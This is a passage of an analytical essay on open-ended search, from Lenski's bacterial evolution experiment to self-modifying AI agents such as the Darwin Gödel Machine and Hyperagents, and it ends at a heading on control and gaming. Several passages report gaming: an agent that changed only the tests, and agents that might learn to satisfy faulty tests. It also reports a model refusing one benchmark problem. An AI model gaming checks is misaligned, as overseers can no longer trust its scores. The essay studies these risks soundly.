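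One might expect such populations to run out of improvements. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this by fitting two curves to the average fitness *w* over 50,000 generations, measured relative to the ancestor. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give them as

*w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431), a hyperbola, and

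*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950, a power law,

where *t* is the number of generations. Both curves flatten over time, but the hyperbola can never exceed 1.7007, while the power law has no ceiling. The power law fitted much better. Even when Wiser and his colleagues fitted it to only the first 20,000 generations, it accurately predicted the later ones. The hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement.

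Lenski and colleagues extended the test to 60,000 generations, with more than 1,100 competitions. They used nine populations because the standard method no longer worked for the other three. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3 percent and the power law a gain of 3.9 percent. The actual gain was 5.1 percent, and all nine populations improved. Wiser (2015) found the same pattern in Avida, a virtual world of evolving computer programs. Fink and Manhart reanalyzed the bacterial data using both the difference and the ratio of growth. The long-term trend was the same by either measure, but which population was fittest depended on the measure.

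Under the power law, fitness rises without limit but extremely slowly. Each further 10 percent gain multiplies the total number of generations needed by about 2.7. At the current 6.6 generations a day, doubling the fitness predicted for generation 60,000 would take about 37,000 years.

Fitness could have an upper limit even though it is still rising, and the same is true of POET's count of solved courses. A curve that has a limit but levels off much later than the hyperbola might fit just as well. If the bacterial genome can't grow beyond some length, there are finitely many possible genomes, so fitness relative to the original ancestor must have a maximum in a fixed environment. Lenski and colleagues allow for this by saying that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time".

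The cause of the curve is also hard to infer from its shape. Wiser and his colleagues explained the curve partly by diminishing returns, meaning that a beneficial mutation helps less when the bacterium is already fit. Baake, González Casanova and colleagues (2018) developed the mathematics of this model further in *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment*. But according to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), a slowing curve on its own barely distinguishes such models from ones in which mutations don't affect each other's benefits. Under uniform diminishing returns, the least fit of the nine populations should have gained the most, but it gained the least. Lenski and colleagues think it got stuck among genomes with fewer useful mutations nearby. A population's improvement can evidently slow while its fitness is still well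 below that of others.

The experiment is good evidence against the assumption that a search under fixed conditions must soon level off. It is weaker evidence for open-ended invention, because growing slightly faster on glucose is mostly an improvement to an existing ability. The most inventive result was the ability to feed on citrate, which evolved in only one population. Citrate had been in the medium from the start, but the researchers had added it for a chemical reason, not as food. A constant environment can therefore contain opportunities that its designers didn't intend.

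### Complexity without a push

Bacteria's continued improvement at the same way of life doesn't explain why some organisms became complex. Lehman and Stanley cite two biologists, Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, for the view that selection may not explain it either. Gould argued in his 1996 book *Full House* that complexity can arise without a drive toward it. Life began near the minimum complexity it needs, so lineages could become more complex but hardly any simpler, and even undirected change would make some of them more complex. Lynch has argued that much genomic complexity arose because selection in small populations was too weak to remove it.

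A simple random walk illustrates Gould's argument. Many lineages start at the minimum complexity and move one unit up or down with equal chance at each step, except that a move down from the minimum has no effect. After 100 steps, they average about 7.5 units above the minimum, and after 10,000 steps about 79. The average keeps rising, although no step favors complexity. The minimum remains the most common value, much as bacteria remain the most common organisms. POET's obstacle courses started from flat ground, so they would tend to become harder for a similar reason.

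Someone who knew the starting point could therefore have predicted that the maximum complexity of organisms would increase, without assuming that selection rewarded complexity. But the random walk explains only the general spread of complexity, not how the parts of a working eye came to fit together. Selection for better sight probably drove many of the steps in the eye's evolution. Biologists can check for a general push toward complexity by comparing descendants with their ancestors in lineages well above the minimum complexity. If there is no push, decreases in complexity should be about as common as increases.

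### Possibilities that nobody can list

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make a more radical argument against a target in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. Before physicists can write a law of motion, they need a *phase space*, the set of all states a system could be in, described by quantities such as position and momentum. Longo and colleagues argue that nobody can define a phase space for evolution, because the relevant quantities are the functions of an organism's parts, and each part has an indefinite number of possible uses that no algorithm can list.

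Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a constant depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish after some of them came to hold water as well as air. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Selection had favored the bladder because it helped fish float, not because it might house worms. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder *enables* the worm but doesn't cause it.

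Longo and colleagues claim that evolution adds new kinds of variables, not just more variables. A new organ, for example, can have a function that nobody has described before. Physicists can already describe systems in which particles appear and disappear, because a new electron has the same known properties as any other. Evolution also could not try every possibility. There are about 10^260 possible proteins 200 amino acids long, and Longo and colleagues estimate that even 10^39 times the lifetime of the universe would be too short to make them all.

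One weakness of the argument is that it moves from what people can't list to what no algorithm could list. Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone can name every way existing human traits might take on new functions in the next three million years. They reasonably expect everyone to say no, but that answer may only reflect how little we know and how long the list would be. At the level of molecules, the possibilities are quite easy to state. All DNA sequences up to a given length form a finite set, like the candidates that an encoding can express.

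Longo and colleagues answer that molecules are the wrong level of description, because selection acts on whole organisms and their functions. They may be right, but then their claim is about how people describe life. It is compatible with Taylor's view that physics and chemistry contained the possibilities all along, as the rules of Conway's Game of Life contained gliders. Some functions also seem fairly predictable. Longo and colleagues themselves mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved very similar eyes.

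Lehman and Stanley need only a weaker version of the argument, that nobody could have named the results in advance. A biologist who knew only the first lungfish might have predicted that its descendants would become better at breathing or swimming, but probably not that they would become a habitat for a new kind of worm.

### Physics as a domain

A critic could still argue that physics and chemistry are evolution's hidden domain, much like the walls of the maze. They have stayed the same throughout the history of life, they exclude most imaginable organisms, and they make some forms far easier to reach than others. But unless one believes in a designer, nobody chose them, so the premise that someone chose the criterion before the run does not hold for nature.

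Whether a domain acts as an objective depends on where it steers the search, not on who set it up, so nature can have a bias even if it has no purpose. Lenski's team chose the glucose, the temperature and the daily transfers, but the same bacteria would face the same selection in a pond that happened to offer identical conditions.

By the three tests, selection in the flask comes closest to having an objective. The conditions are fixed, and selection strongly favors bacteria that grow faster on glucose, which anyone could have predicted. The bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations, and it is unclear whether the improvements can run out.

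In nature as a whole, the basic rule is also fixed. Heritable types that leave more descendants become more common. But which types those are depends on the place and on the other organisms there. Biologists can therefore often predict the direction of selection on one trait in one population without being able to name a region that all of life is heading for. If relative fitness is defined as fitness divided by the population's average, its average is always 1, however capable the organisms become, and a new type can still do better. Evolution may stall because useful mutations are missing, or end because a species dies out, but it can't finish by reaching the highest possible relative fitness.

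## Systems that change their own criteria, and the regress this starts

In nature, organisms keep changing which traits help others survive, and nobody has to approve the changes. Novelty search also changes how it ranks candidates during a run, but the behavior description and the formula stay as the designer wrote them. Some programs revise these parts too, for example by learning a new behavior description or replacing the judge. Such a revision might seem to remove an objective hidden in the old description or judge, but critics can reply that the program still needs some way to choose among revisions.

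### The regress

Written out in steps, the critics' reply is an argument about levels:

1. A system that revises its criterion could make many different revisions, and it keeps some and drops others.
2. Something determines which revisions it keeps.
3. That something either stays fixed for the whole run or changes too.
4. If it stays fixed, the system still has a fixed criterion, one level higher than before.
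5. If it changes, something else determines which of its changes survive, and step 3 applies to that in turn.
6. A program has a finite amount of code, so it can't contain an endless stack of separate rules. The stack has to end in a fixed rule, loop back so that the parts judge one another, or leave the decision to something outside the program.

The "something" in step 2 could be chance. A program could revise its criterion at random and keep every revision, but then we would have no reason to expect later criteria to be better than earlier ones.

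The argument has the same gap as the original critique, because the fixed rule in step 4 does not have to steer the search toward a target or run out.

### Creativity one level up

Researchers who study creativity have a similar problem. In the early 1990s, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished exploratory creativity, which works within a set of rules, from transformational creativity, which changes the rules. A chess player who finds a new opening is exploring, while someone who invents a new piece is transforming the game. According to *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025), transformation changes a field's "enabling constraints", the assumptions and boundaries that determine which works make sense in it.

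*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) began to formalize Boden's ideas. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates Wiggins's account in a later notation. An exploratory system consists of a universe of candidates *P*, a rule *N* that determines which candidates belong to the space, a measure of value *V*, and a procedure *Q* for getting from known candidates to new ones. A transformational system has the same four parts, but each of its candidates is an exploratory system's triple (*N*, *V*, *Q*).

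In the maze, *N* allows any network that the encoding can express, *V* is the novelty of the end position, and *Q* is mutation. At the higher level, this triple is one candidate, and a triple that uses wall collisions instead of end positions is another. Choosing between them requires a separate measure of value, *V*^meta, such as how many maze exits each triple finds in a trial run. Wiggins's account therefore includes step 2 of the regress, because transformation is exploration with its own criterion.

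Whether a system has changed its rules can depend on how one describes it. Suppose a program compares robots by end position for 100 generations and by collisions after that. One could say that it switched criteria, or that it always followed one criterion with the generation number as an input. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) finds a similar ambiguity in human creativity, where one can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration only by choosing when the exploration starts.

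One can describe any self-revising program in this second way, so finding a fixed part in it isn't very informative. The other two tests, whether the fixed part steers the search and whether it can be used up, matter more here.

### Learning what counts as different

DeLeNoX, a system from 2013, breeds small pictures of spaceships for arcade games. In *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2021) assume that every search has biases, and they try to detect and counter the biases of a run. The system alternates between an exploration phase, in which novelty search looks for ships that differ from one another, and a transformation phase, in which an autoencoder trains on those ships. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from the list. That list becomes the behavior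 description for the next exploration phase.

DeLeNoX thus learns which visual features vary most among the ships it has found so far. The learning rule stays fixed. It reduces the average squared error between the pixels of the original and the rebuilt picture, which favors large features. The autoencoder sees 1,225 pixels, the left half of a 49-by-49 picture. Leaving out a wing of 200 pixels adds 0.16 to the error, while leaving out an antenna of five pixels adds 0.004. An autoencoder that can store only a few numbers per picture will probably record wings before antennas, so the next phase will look for new kinds of wing. One could predict this from the error formula without seeing any ships.

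The picture format and the rules for a usable ship also stay fixed. Each column of pixels can contain at most one vertical bar, and the ship must be in one piece and fill at least half the picture's height and width. Liapis and colleagues say that DeLeNoX changes the bias of the search, not its constraints. Earlier phases could in principle have found every ship that later phases find, but were very unlikely to. In Wiggins's terms, DeLeNoX revises *V* and leaves *N* unchanged. The fixed space is still large, since the format can express about 10^77 half-ships before the rules exclude some of them.

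*Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (2022) reports that others have used similar methods to discover robot behaviors. AURORA, which Antoine Cully introduced in 2019, trains an autoencoder on a robot's sensor data and uses the compressed data to describe the robot's behavior. Designers don't have to decide in advance that the robot's end position matters, but they still choose the sensors, and the autoencoder still learns by reducing its reconstruction error.

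HOLMES, the system in *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems*, collects many descriptions, whereas DeLeNoX and AURORA use one at a time. It explores Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life with continuous values, and begins with a single autoencoder. When that network's reconstruction error stops falling, HOLMES freezes the network, sorts the patterns into groups with a standard clustering method, and gives each group a new autoencoder that can reuse what the old one learned. Meanwhile, the search repeatedly picks one of the descriptions and looks for patterns that are new according to it.

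HOLMES therefore learns both the descriptions and how many it needs, but the reconstruction error, the trigger for splitting and the clustering method stay fixed. HOLMES's developers, including Etcheverry and Chan, acknowledge that an engineer's choice of training and clustering methods greatly influences which patterns the search selects.

Keeping old descriptions has advantages and drawbacks. DeLeNoX empties its archive before each exploration phase, so it can count ships it has already found as new. HOLMES stores everything it finds, but it never redraws the boundary between two groups. For example, if an early split separates patterns by size, later descriptions will still separate large and small patterns, even if shape turns out to matter more.

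### Replacing the judge

A learned description changes what counts as different. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes a system that can also change what counts as good. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that each species adapts to competitors that are evolving too. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, it searches for better agents by editing their code. It stores a tree of workspaces, each containing agents that do tasks, judges that assess them, and a meta-agent that edits the code of all three. The search goes as follows:

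1. The program freezes one judge for each kind of work that needs one. This judge serves for a whole *epoch*, the period between two checkpoints.
2. During the epoch, meta-agents edit copies of promising workspaces, and the program tests the agents in them. The frozen judge marks their papers or proofs as pass or fail.
3. The edited workspaces also contain edited judges. The program tests these challengers on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as papers with known decisions to accept or reject them.
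4. At the checkpoint, the best challenger replaces the judge if its score on the anchor is higher. The old judge wins ties.
5. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old judge. It keeps the agents themselves and any scores that came from elsewhere, such as software tests.
6. The new judge is frozen and the next epoch begins.

The score in step 4 is a cautious estimate that rewards evidence as well as accuracy. For a judge with *S* right and *F* wrong verdicts, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution. A judge with 45 right verdicts out of 50 scores about 0.80, so it ranks higher than a judge with 5 out of 5, which scores about 0.61.

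The erasure in step 5 prevents old verdicts from outweighing the new judge's verdicts. When the researchers turned off the erasure, replacing the judge barely changed the ranking of agents.

### What the changing judge achieved

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the program evolved a coder together with a reviewer of its code. The best coder passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1 percent), compared with 21 (75.0 percent) for the best coder from a similar search with fixed evaluation. The difference is only two tasks, and each figure comes from a single search.

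The reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to this result. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 percent of the patches that failed their tests. The last reviewer accepted only 21 percent, but it took over after the program had produced the winning coder. Shared code may be a better explanation, since 83 percent of the accepted code edits changed parts that the coder and the reviewer both used. An improvement made for one could therefore help the other.

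The results for paper writing are stronger. Four automated reviewers each judged 100 papers by the baseline's writer and 100 by the best writer that evolved with a changing reviewer.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer's papers accepted | Co-evolved writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 1% | 5% |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12% | 40% |
| Baseline's reviewer | 64% | 86% |
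| Co-evolved reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

Finding the best writer took about five times as much search as finding the baseline writer, but another co-evolved writer reached 38.8 percent acceptance with about as much search as the baseline. Acceptance rose with all four reviewers, including three that hadn't evolved alongside the writer, so the writer probably didn't just learn the quirks of the reviewers it evolved with. But all four reviewers are language models, and no person read the papers.

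The choice of graders on the panel can change the conclusion. In a similar experiment with mathematical proofs, the best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a hand-engineered prover averaged 4.07 when the panel included the co-evolved grader. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

In another comparison, the reviewer stayed fixed. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search. One would expect a fixed judge that rates each result on its own to stop being useful in this way.

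In the reward-design experiment, agents wrote the reward functions used to train a four-legged robot. The search scored these functions on walking, but the final test was jumping. One version of the search made the walking task harder by adding an obstacle after 20 evaluations and a wider one after 50. With the obstacles, the robot's average peak height in the jumping test was 0.365 meters, compared with 0.306 without them, and all five searches produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five. The criterion changed during these runs, but on a schedule people had written beforehand, as when a robot is trained on a series of graded tasks.

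### What the Red Queen Gödel Machine can't revise

The meta-agents can edit the agents, the judges and their own code, but not the scoring harness, which runs the tests, compares judges on the anchor and erases old scores. The regress therefore ends in a fixed rule and a fixed set of labels.

A fixed anchor also limits how many times the judge can improve. If the program could measure accuracy exactly on *N* equally weighted examples, each new judge would have to get at least one more example right than the last, so the judge could be replaced at most *N* times, or 100 times with 100 labeled papers.

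In practice, the program works from estimates, and it can also add a changing part to the reviewer's score. When a reviewer is replaced, the papers it accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers get credit for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score depends on its accuracy on good papers in the anchor, a quarter on its accuracy on bad ones, and a quarter on how much of the pool it rejects. These weights stay fixed as the pool changes with each replacement. The DeepSWE search, which also used a pool, replaced its reviewer 11 times but used only 8 different reviewers, so some must have returned after being replaced.

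The paper writer and the prover have no anchor, and their scores come from whichever judge is in place. A pass from a lenient judge isn't comparable to a pass from a strict one, so the program can identify the best writer of an epoch but not of the whole run. The researchers had to bring in the panel afterwards to compare writers from different epochs.

### What selects in *The View from Nowhere*

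*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is about how to use evidence from a whole population of coding agents. Most earlier systems base changes to an agent on its own failures, or on those of a few selected parents. Its method instead compares how all available agents did on the same task. The title comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and could be misread as describing a search without any standpoint of its own.

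In one case, 17 agents attempted a programming task. Six solved it, ten handed in an empty patch, and one changed only the tests. A language model compared the records and found that giving agents more retries hadn't reliably prevented empty patches. The program then gave a new agent a check for empty patches and a limited number of repair attempts.

The method uses this evidence only to propose changes, and benchmark scores still determine what happens to the resulting agents. Each new agent first attempts ten tasks. It must solve at least one on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, or four on the Polyglot benchmark, before it attempts 50 more. The method picks parents for the next generation using a rule that combines performance and novelty, and the agent with the highest score on all 60 tasks wins. The agents can't modify the evaluation code. In Wiggins's terms, the system improves *Q*,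 its way of producing candidates, but doesn't change *V*.

Better proposals seem to help a lot. The winning agents solved 72.1 percent of SWE-bench tasks and 96.7 percent of Polyglot tasks, compared with 68.9 and 90.8 percent for Group-Evolving Agents under matched conditions. But in one Polyglot run, the more efficient search also reached the maximum score on its fixed criterion sooner. An agent solved all 60 search tasks in generation 2, counting from 0, so no later agent could score higher, though the run continued through generation 19.

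### Three ways to end the regress

The learned descriptions, the Red Queen Gödel Machine and Yan and colleagues' method all have a fixed top level. People can inspect that level and measure progress by it, but if it is wrong, nothing in the program can correct it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* acknowledges that even a good anchor limits judges to the anchor's own standard, so any improvement beyond that standard needs additional objectives.

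Another option is to evaluate the changing parts against one another, as Brant and Stanley do with mazes and robots. No single part then sets the standard, but the parts can cycle. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a program that always adopts the winner will be back where it started after three replacements, although each one looked like an improvement.

Judges that rely on one another can also drift. Suppose that in every round, two reviewers each set their acceptance rate to the average of their two rates, but each misses by a random error of about 1 percentage point. They usually stay within a point or two of each other, yet their shared rate typically wanders about 7 points from where it started after 100 rounds, and about 14 after 400. Checking only whether they agree would not reveal this drift.

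Even a weak anchor would prevent this. If both reviewers also move a tenth of the way toward the acceptance rate in a set of human decisions, their shared rate typically strays from it by only about 1.6 points, however long they continue, or by about 5 points if they move a hundredth of the way. But if the human rate is 10 points too high, the anchor will hold them near the wrong value.

A program can also leave the decision to the outside world. A robot falls over or stays upright regardless of what any judge predicts, and in Lenski's flasks nobody has to decide which bacteria grow faster. This is the most convincing way to end the regress because the correction doesn't depend on a rule that someone wrote. But a physical test can only show whether a robot walks, so a program has to ask people whether the walk is interesting. Etcheverry and her colleagues report that a small amount of feedback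 from a user helped HOLMES focus on the kind of variety that user wanted. Asking people lets a standard change without a rule in the program for changing it, but it makes the search depend on how much time people have.

### Does a loose top level matter?

A fixed top level can constrain a search tightly or hardly at all. The 60 Polyglot tasks are an explicit objective, and one run exhausted them in three generations. DeLeNoX's pixel error favors large features but leaves a vast number of ships to find, so "bias" is a better term for it than "objective".

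The Red Queen Gödel Machine's anchor is harder to classify. For reviewers it is an objective, because it is fixed, it favors those that agree with past decisions, and a reviewer could in principle get every example right. It constrains writers much less. A hundred labels determine the verdicts on only a hundred papers, and many different reviewers could match all of them but disagree about papers not yet written. Writers can therefore keep facing new standards while the anchor stays the same.

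But an anchor that leaves so much open can't correct much either. The baseline's reviewer agreed with the human decisions on 88 percent of held-out papers. It accepted 45 percent of these human-written papers, but 64 percent of papers by the baseline's writer and 86 percent of papers by the best co-evolved writer. The reviewer may have been biased toward machine-written text, or the machine-written papers may have been better. The anchor contained only human-written papers, so it couldn't be used to tell which. The designers in effect settled the question themselves by rewarding reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted.

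## What this means for AI agents that rewrite themselves

The Red Queen Gödel Machine belongs to a family of programs that look for better AI agents by letting agents edit their own code. The family is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design published by Schmidhuber in 2003, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies on tests instead. Its program changes an agent's code, runs the new version on a coding benchmark, and uses the score to help choose which agents to change next.

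### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

An agent in this system is a language model together with the Python code around it, which contains its prompts, tools and workflow. Only the code changes. The run starts with one simple agent, and each turn goes as follows:

1. The program picks parents from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
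3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten benchmark tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code.
5. A new agent that runs and can edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

If agent *i* solves a fraction *αᵢ* of its tasks and has *nᵢ* working offspring, its weight is

*wᵢ* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*αᵢ* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *nᵢ*),

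and its chance of becoming the next parent is *wᵢ* divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose agent A solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four working offspring, while B solves 40 percent, C solves 20 percent, and neither has any. A's chance is 24 percent, B's is 65 percent and C's is 11 percent. An agent that solves every task can't become a parent at all.

Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it only counts an agent's offspring. It doesn't compare what agents do, so an exact copy of an old agent would get the full bonus.

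### Gains and ablations

After 80 turns, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole ones, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

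Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. The Polyglot figures in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

They describe the last version as the one without open-ended exploration, and it made almost no progress. But the second row shows that ordinary hill climbing with a memory, which keeps old agents and always improves the best one, recovers 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench. Also improving weaker agents accounts for the other 10 points or so. A full run on SWE-bench also cost more, at about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run of either of the last two versions.

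The extra 10 points do fit Lehman and Stanley's argument about stepping stones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a program that always picked the highest-scoring agent so far would probably have abandoned that lineage.

SWE-bench Verified proved less reliable than it seemed in 2025. The paper uses it because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

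The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, twice as much as the first agent, so it had learned more than the quirks of one benchmark. The agent developed on Polyglot beat the first agent there by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points when the researchers swapped its language model for two others. Gains this small are weak evidence that the improvements generalize, though Zhang and colleagues count them as support for that claim.

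### What the successors change

An agent's own score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, therefore rates an agent by its clade (the agent and all its descendants). Suppose one agent solves 50 percent of the tasks but its offspring average 40, while another solves 40 percent and its offspring average 55. A clade measure favors the second. Novelty search similarly favors evolvable robots, but the clade measure rewards descendants for scoring higher rather than for behaving differently.

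*Group-Evolving Agents* changes what agents can learn from. It picks two parents at a time and shows each of them the other's code changes, failed attempts and logs. It ranks possible parents by

score = *α* × √novelty,

where novelty is calculated as in novelty search, with four neighbors and a distance that compares the lists of tasks two agents solved. An agent that solves the same tasks by a completely different method has no novelty, so the benchmark supplies the behavior description as well as the score.

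Under this method, agents reached 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3 percent on Polyglot. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced about as many agents with the same models reached 56.7 and 68.3 percent. The comparison is fair, but the rise from 20.0 to 71.0 percent on SWE-bench isn't all due to self-modification, because the researchers switched to a stronger language model for the last third of the run.

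*Hyperagents* lets agents edit more of the system than the Darwin Gödel Machine does, where people wrote the step that suggests improvements and agents can't change it. The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that agents who do better on the benchmark will be better at improving themselves. This is plausible for coding, but an agent that learned to write better poetry wouldn't necessarily become better at editing its own code. A hyperagent therefore combines a task agent with a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

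Hyperagents' scores on Polyglot rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, about as far as those of the original program's agents. Hyperagents also learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, scoring 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a human-designed reviewer. They started at 0 on that task only because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format.

The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They took meta agents from runs on paper review and robot rewards and had them develop graders for mathematical proofs. After 50 turns, these graders scored 0.62, while the original meta agent's graders scored 0. The transferred meta agents had added a performance tracker and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts, which seem useful for almost any task. But part of the gain may again have come from learning the answer format.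 When the meta agents could keep changing over 200 turns, runs that started with transferred agents reached 0.64 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

| System | What agents can edit | What stays outside their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their own prompts, tools and workflow | The model, the benchmark, the suggestion step, parent choice and admission |
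| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Their own code | The model, the benchmark and the clade measure |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Their own prompts, tools and workflow, using evidence from the group | The model, the benchmark, parent choice and admission |
| Hyperagents | Their own code, including the part that makes changes | The model, the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, parent choice |

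### What "open-ended" means in these systems

The table shows why *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automatically designed optimizers, goes too far in saying that making the modification procedure editable yields "fully open-ended systems". *Hyperagents* itself lists the fixed tasks and the fixed selection of agents as limits on unbounded progress.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* uses "open-ended exploration" for the way the program maintains its archive and chooses parents. An agent with a poor score can still become a parent, so the search can go through low-scoring agents to reach better ones. But the benchmark still sets the objective, because it determines which agents are likely to become parents and which one counts as the best. The paper acknowledges this when it suggests that a future version could develop new tasks alongside the agents and so escape a single objective, "as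 in true open-ended processes".

The benchmark is a full objective by the three tests, but it is not hidden, because anyone can read its list of tasks.

### Does a fixed objective mean that improvement must stop?

A fixed criterion doesn't have to have a maximum score, but most of these benchmarks are fixed and do have one, and one of Yan and colleagues' Polyglot runs reached it in generation 2. A search can continue after that, but its rules for choosing parents no longer make sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine excludes agents with perfect scores as parents and keeps breeding from worse ones. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, once five agents solve every task used to measure novelty, each has four neighbors with identical results, so its novelty and its parent score fall to almost zero.

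Even so, agents can keep improving after a search has no more to gain from its benchmark. People can supply harder tasks or a better model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their best agent's SWE-bench score rose from 50 to 59.5 percent without any further search. The meta agents in *Hyperagents* also gained a skill that the benchmark didn't measure directly and could use it on new tasks.

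The argument that improvement must stop fails if the objective has no ceiling. Lenski's bacteria were still getting fitter after 60,000 generations in the same conditions. But a search can get stuck well below any ceiling, as the walking robots did. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that kept only its latest agent got stuck with only 23 percent of its benchmark solved, so the search or the model must have limited it. Zhang and colleagues say that the frozen language model limits the full version too.

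The third possibility is that the score keeps rising after it stops measuring what people want. An agent that learned to satisfy faulty tests on SWE-bench would score higher without writing better code. The Darwin Gödel Machine unnecessarily increases this risk by giving the benchmark's private tests to the model that suggests improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorized the answers.

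A misleading score is harder to notice than a score stuck at 100 percent, because it still looks like progress. Critics who warn only that a fixed objective will halt improvement may therefore be worrying about the less serious problem.

### Research without a score

Agents that automate AI research would have to do more than solve tasks with ready-made tests. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues reported two "shadow evaluations" in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which agents worked on the main questions of unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for models and computing, and did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results.

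The reviewers rejected both papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped these after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. Many of the problems that the experts later raised had already appeared in automated reviews, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

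An early test on bad data can mislead agents about which ideas are promising, just as distance from the exit can be a misleading measure of progress through a maze. An archive would at least have preserved the ideas the agents abandoned, but they would still have had to judge which ones to revisit.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew agents had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues say that members of their team are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, and that they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it. The collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into early conclusions.

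If agents' judgment stays weak, it could limit progress even where they are very fast. If they made 80 percent of AI research a hundred times faster and the other 20 percent stayed at its current speed, research as a whole would speed up less than fivefold.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) reported much better results on one part of research judgment. The benchmark has eight AI research problems. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code and stays the same in every run. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt is the baseline.

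A model's *compute multiplier* measures how efficiently it uses experiments. If the expert baseline needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also refused one of the eight problems.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. At these rates, the multiplier grows about 16-fold a year and the final score about 1.8-fold. The number of experiments models need to reach a given result is falling quickly, but their final results are improving much more slowly.

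These findings are compatible with the shadow evaluations. In TasteVal, people choose the problem, and the model can check its progress against a score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately made the tasks easy to verify. The shadow evaluations gave agents a question but no score. They also used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so progress since then may explain some of the difference.

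Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for models. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77 percent. However, TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, not whether the preferred projects would have succeeded. A self-improving system that relied on such a model to choose its research would need some other way to discover bad choices.

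### Control, gaming and unpredictability

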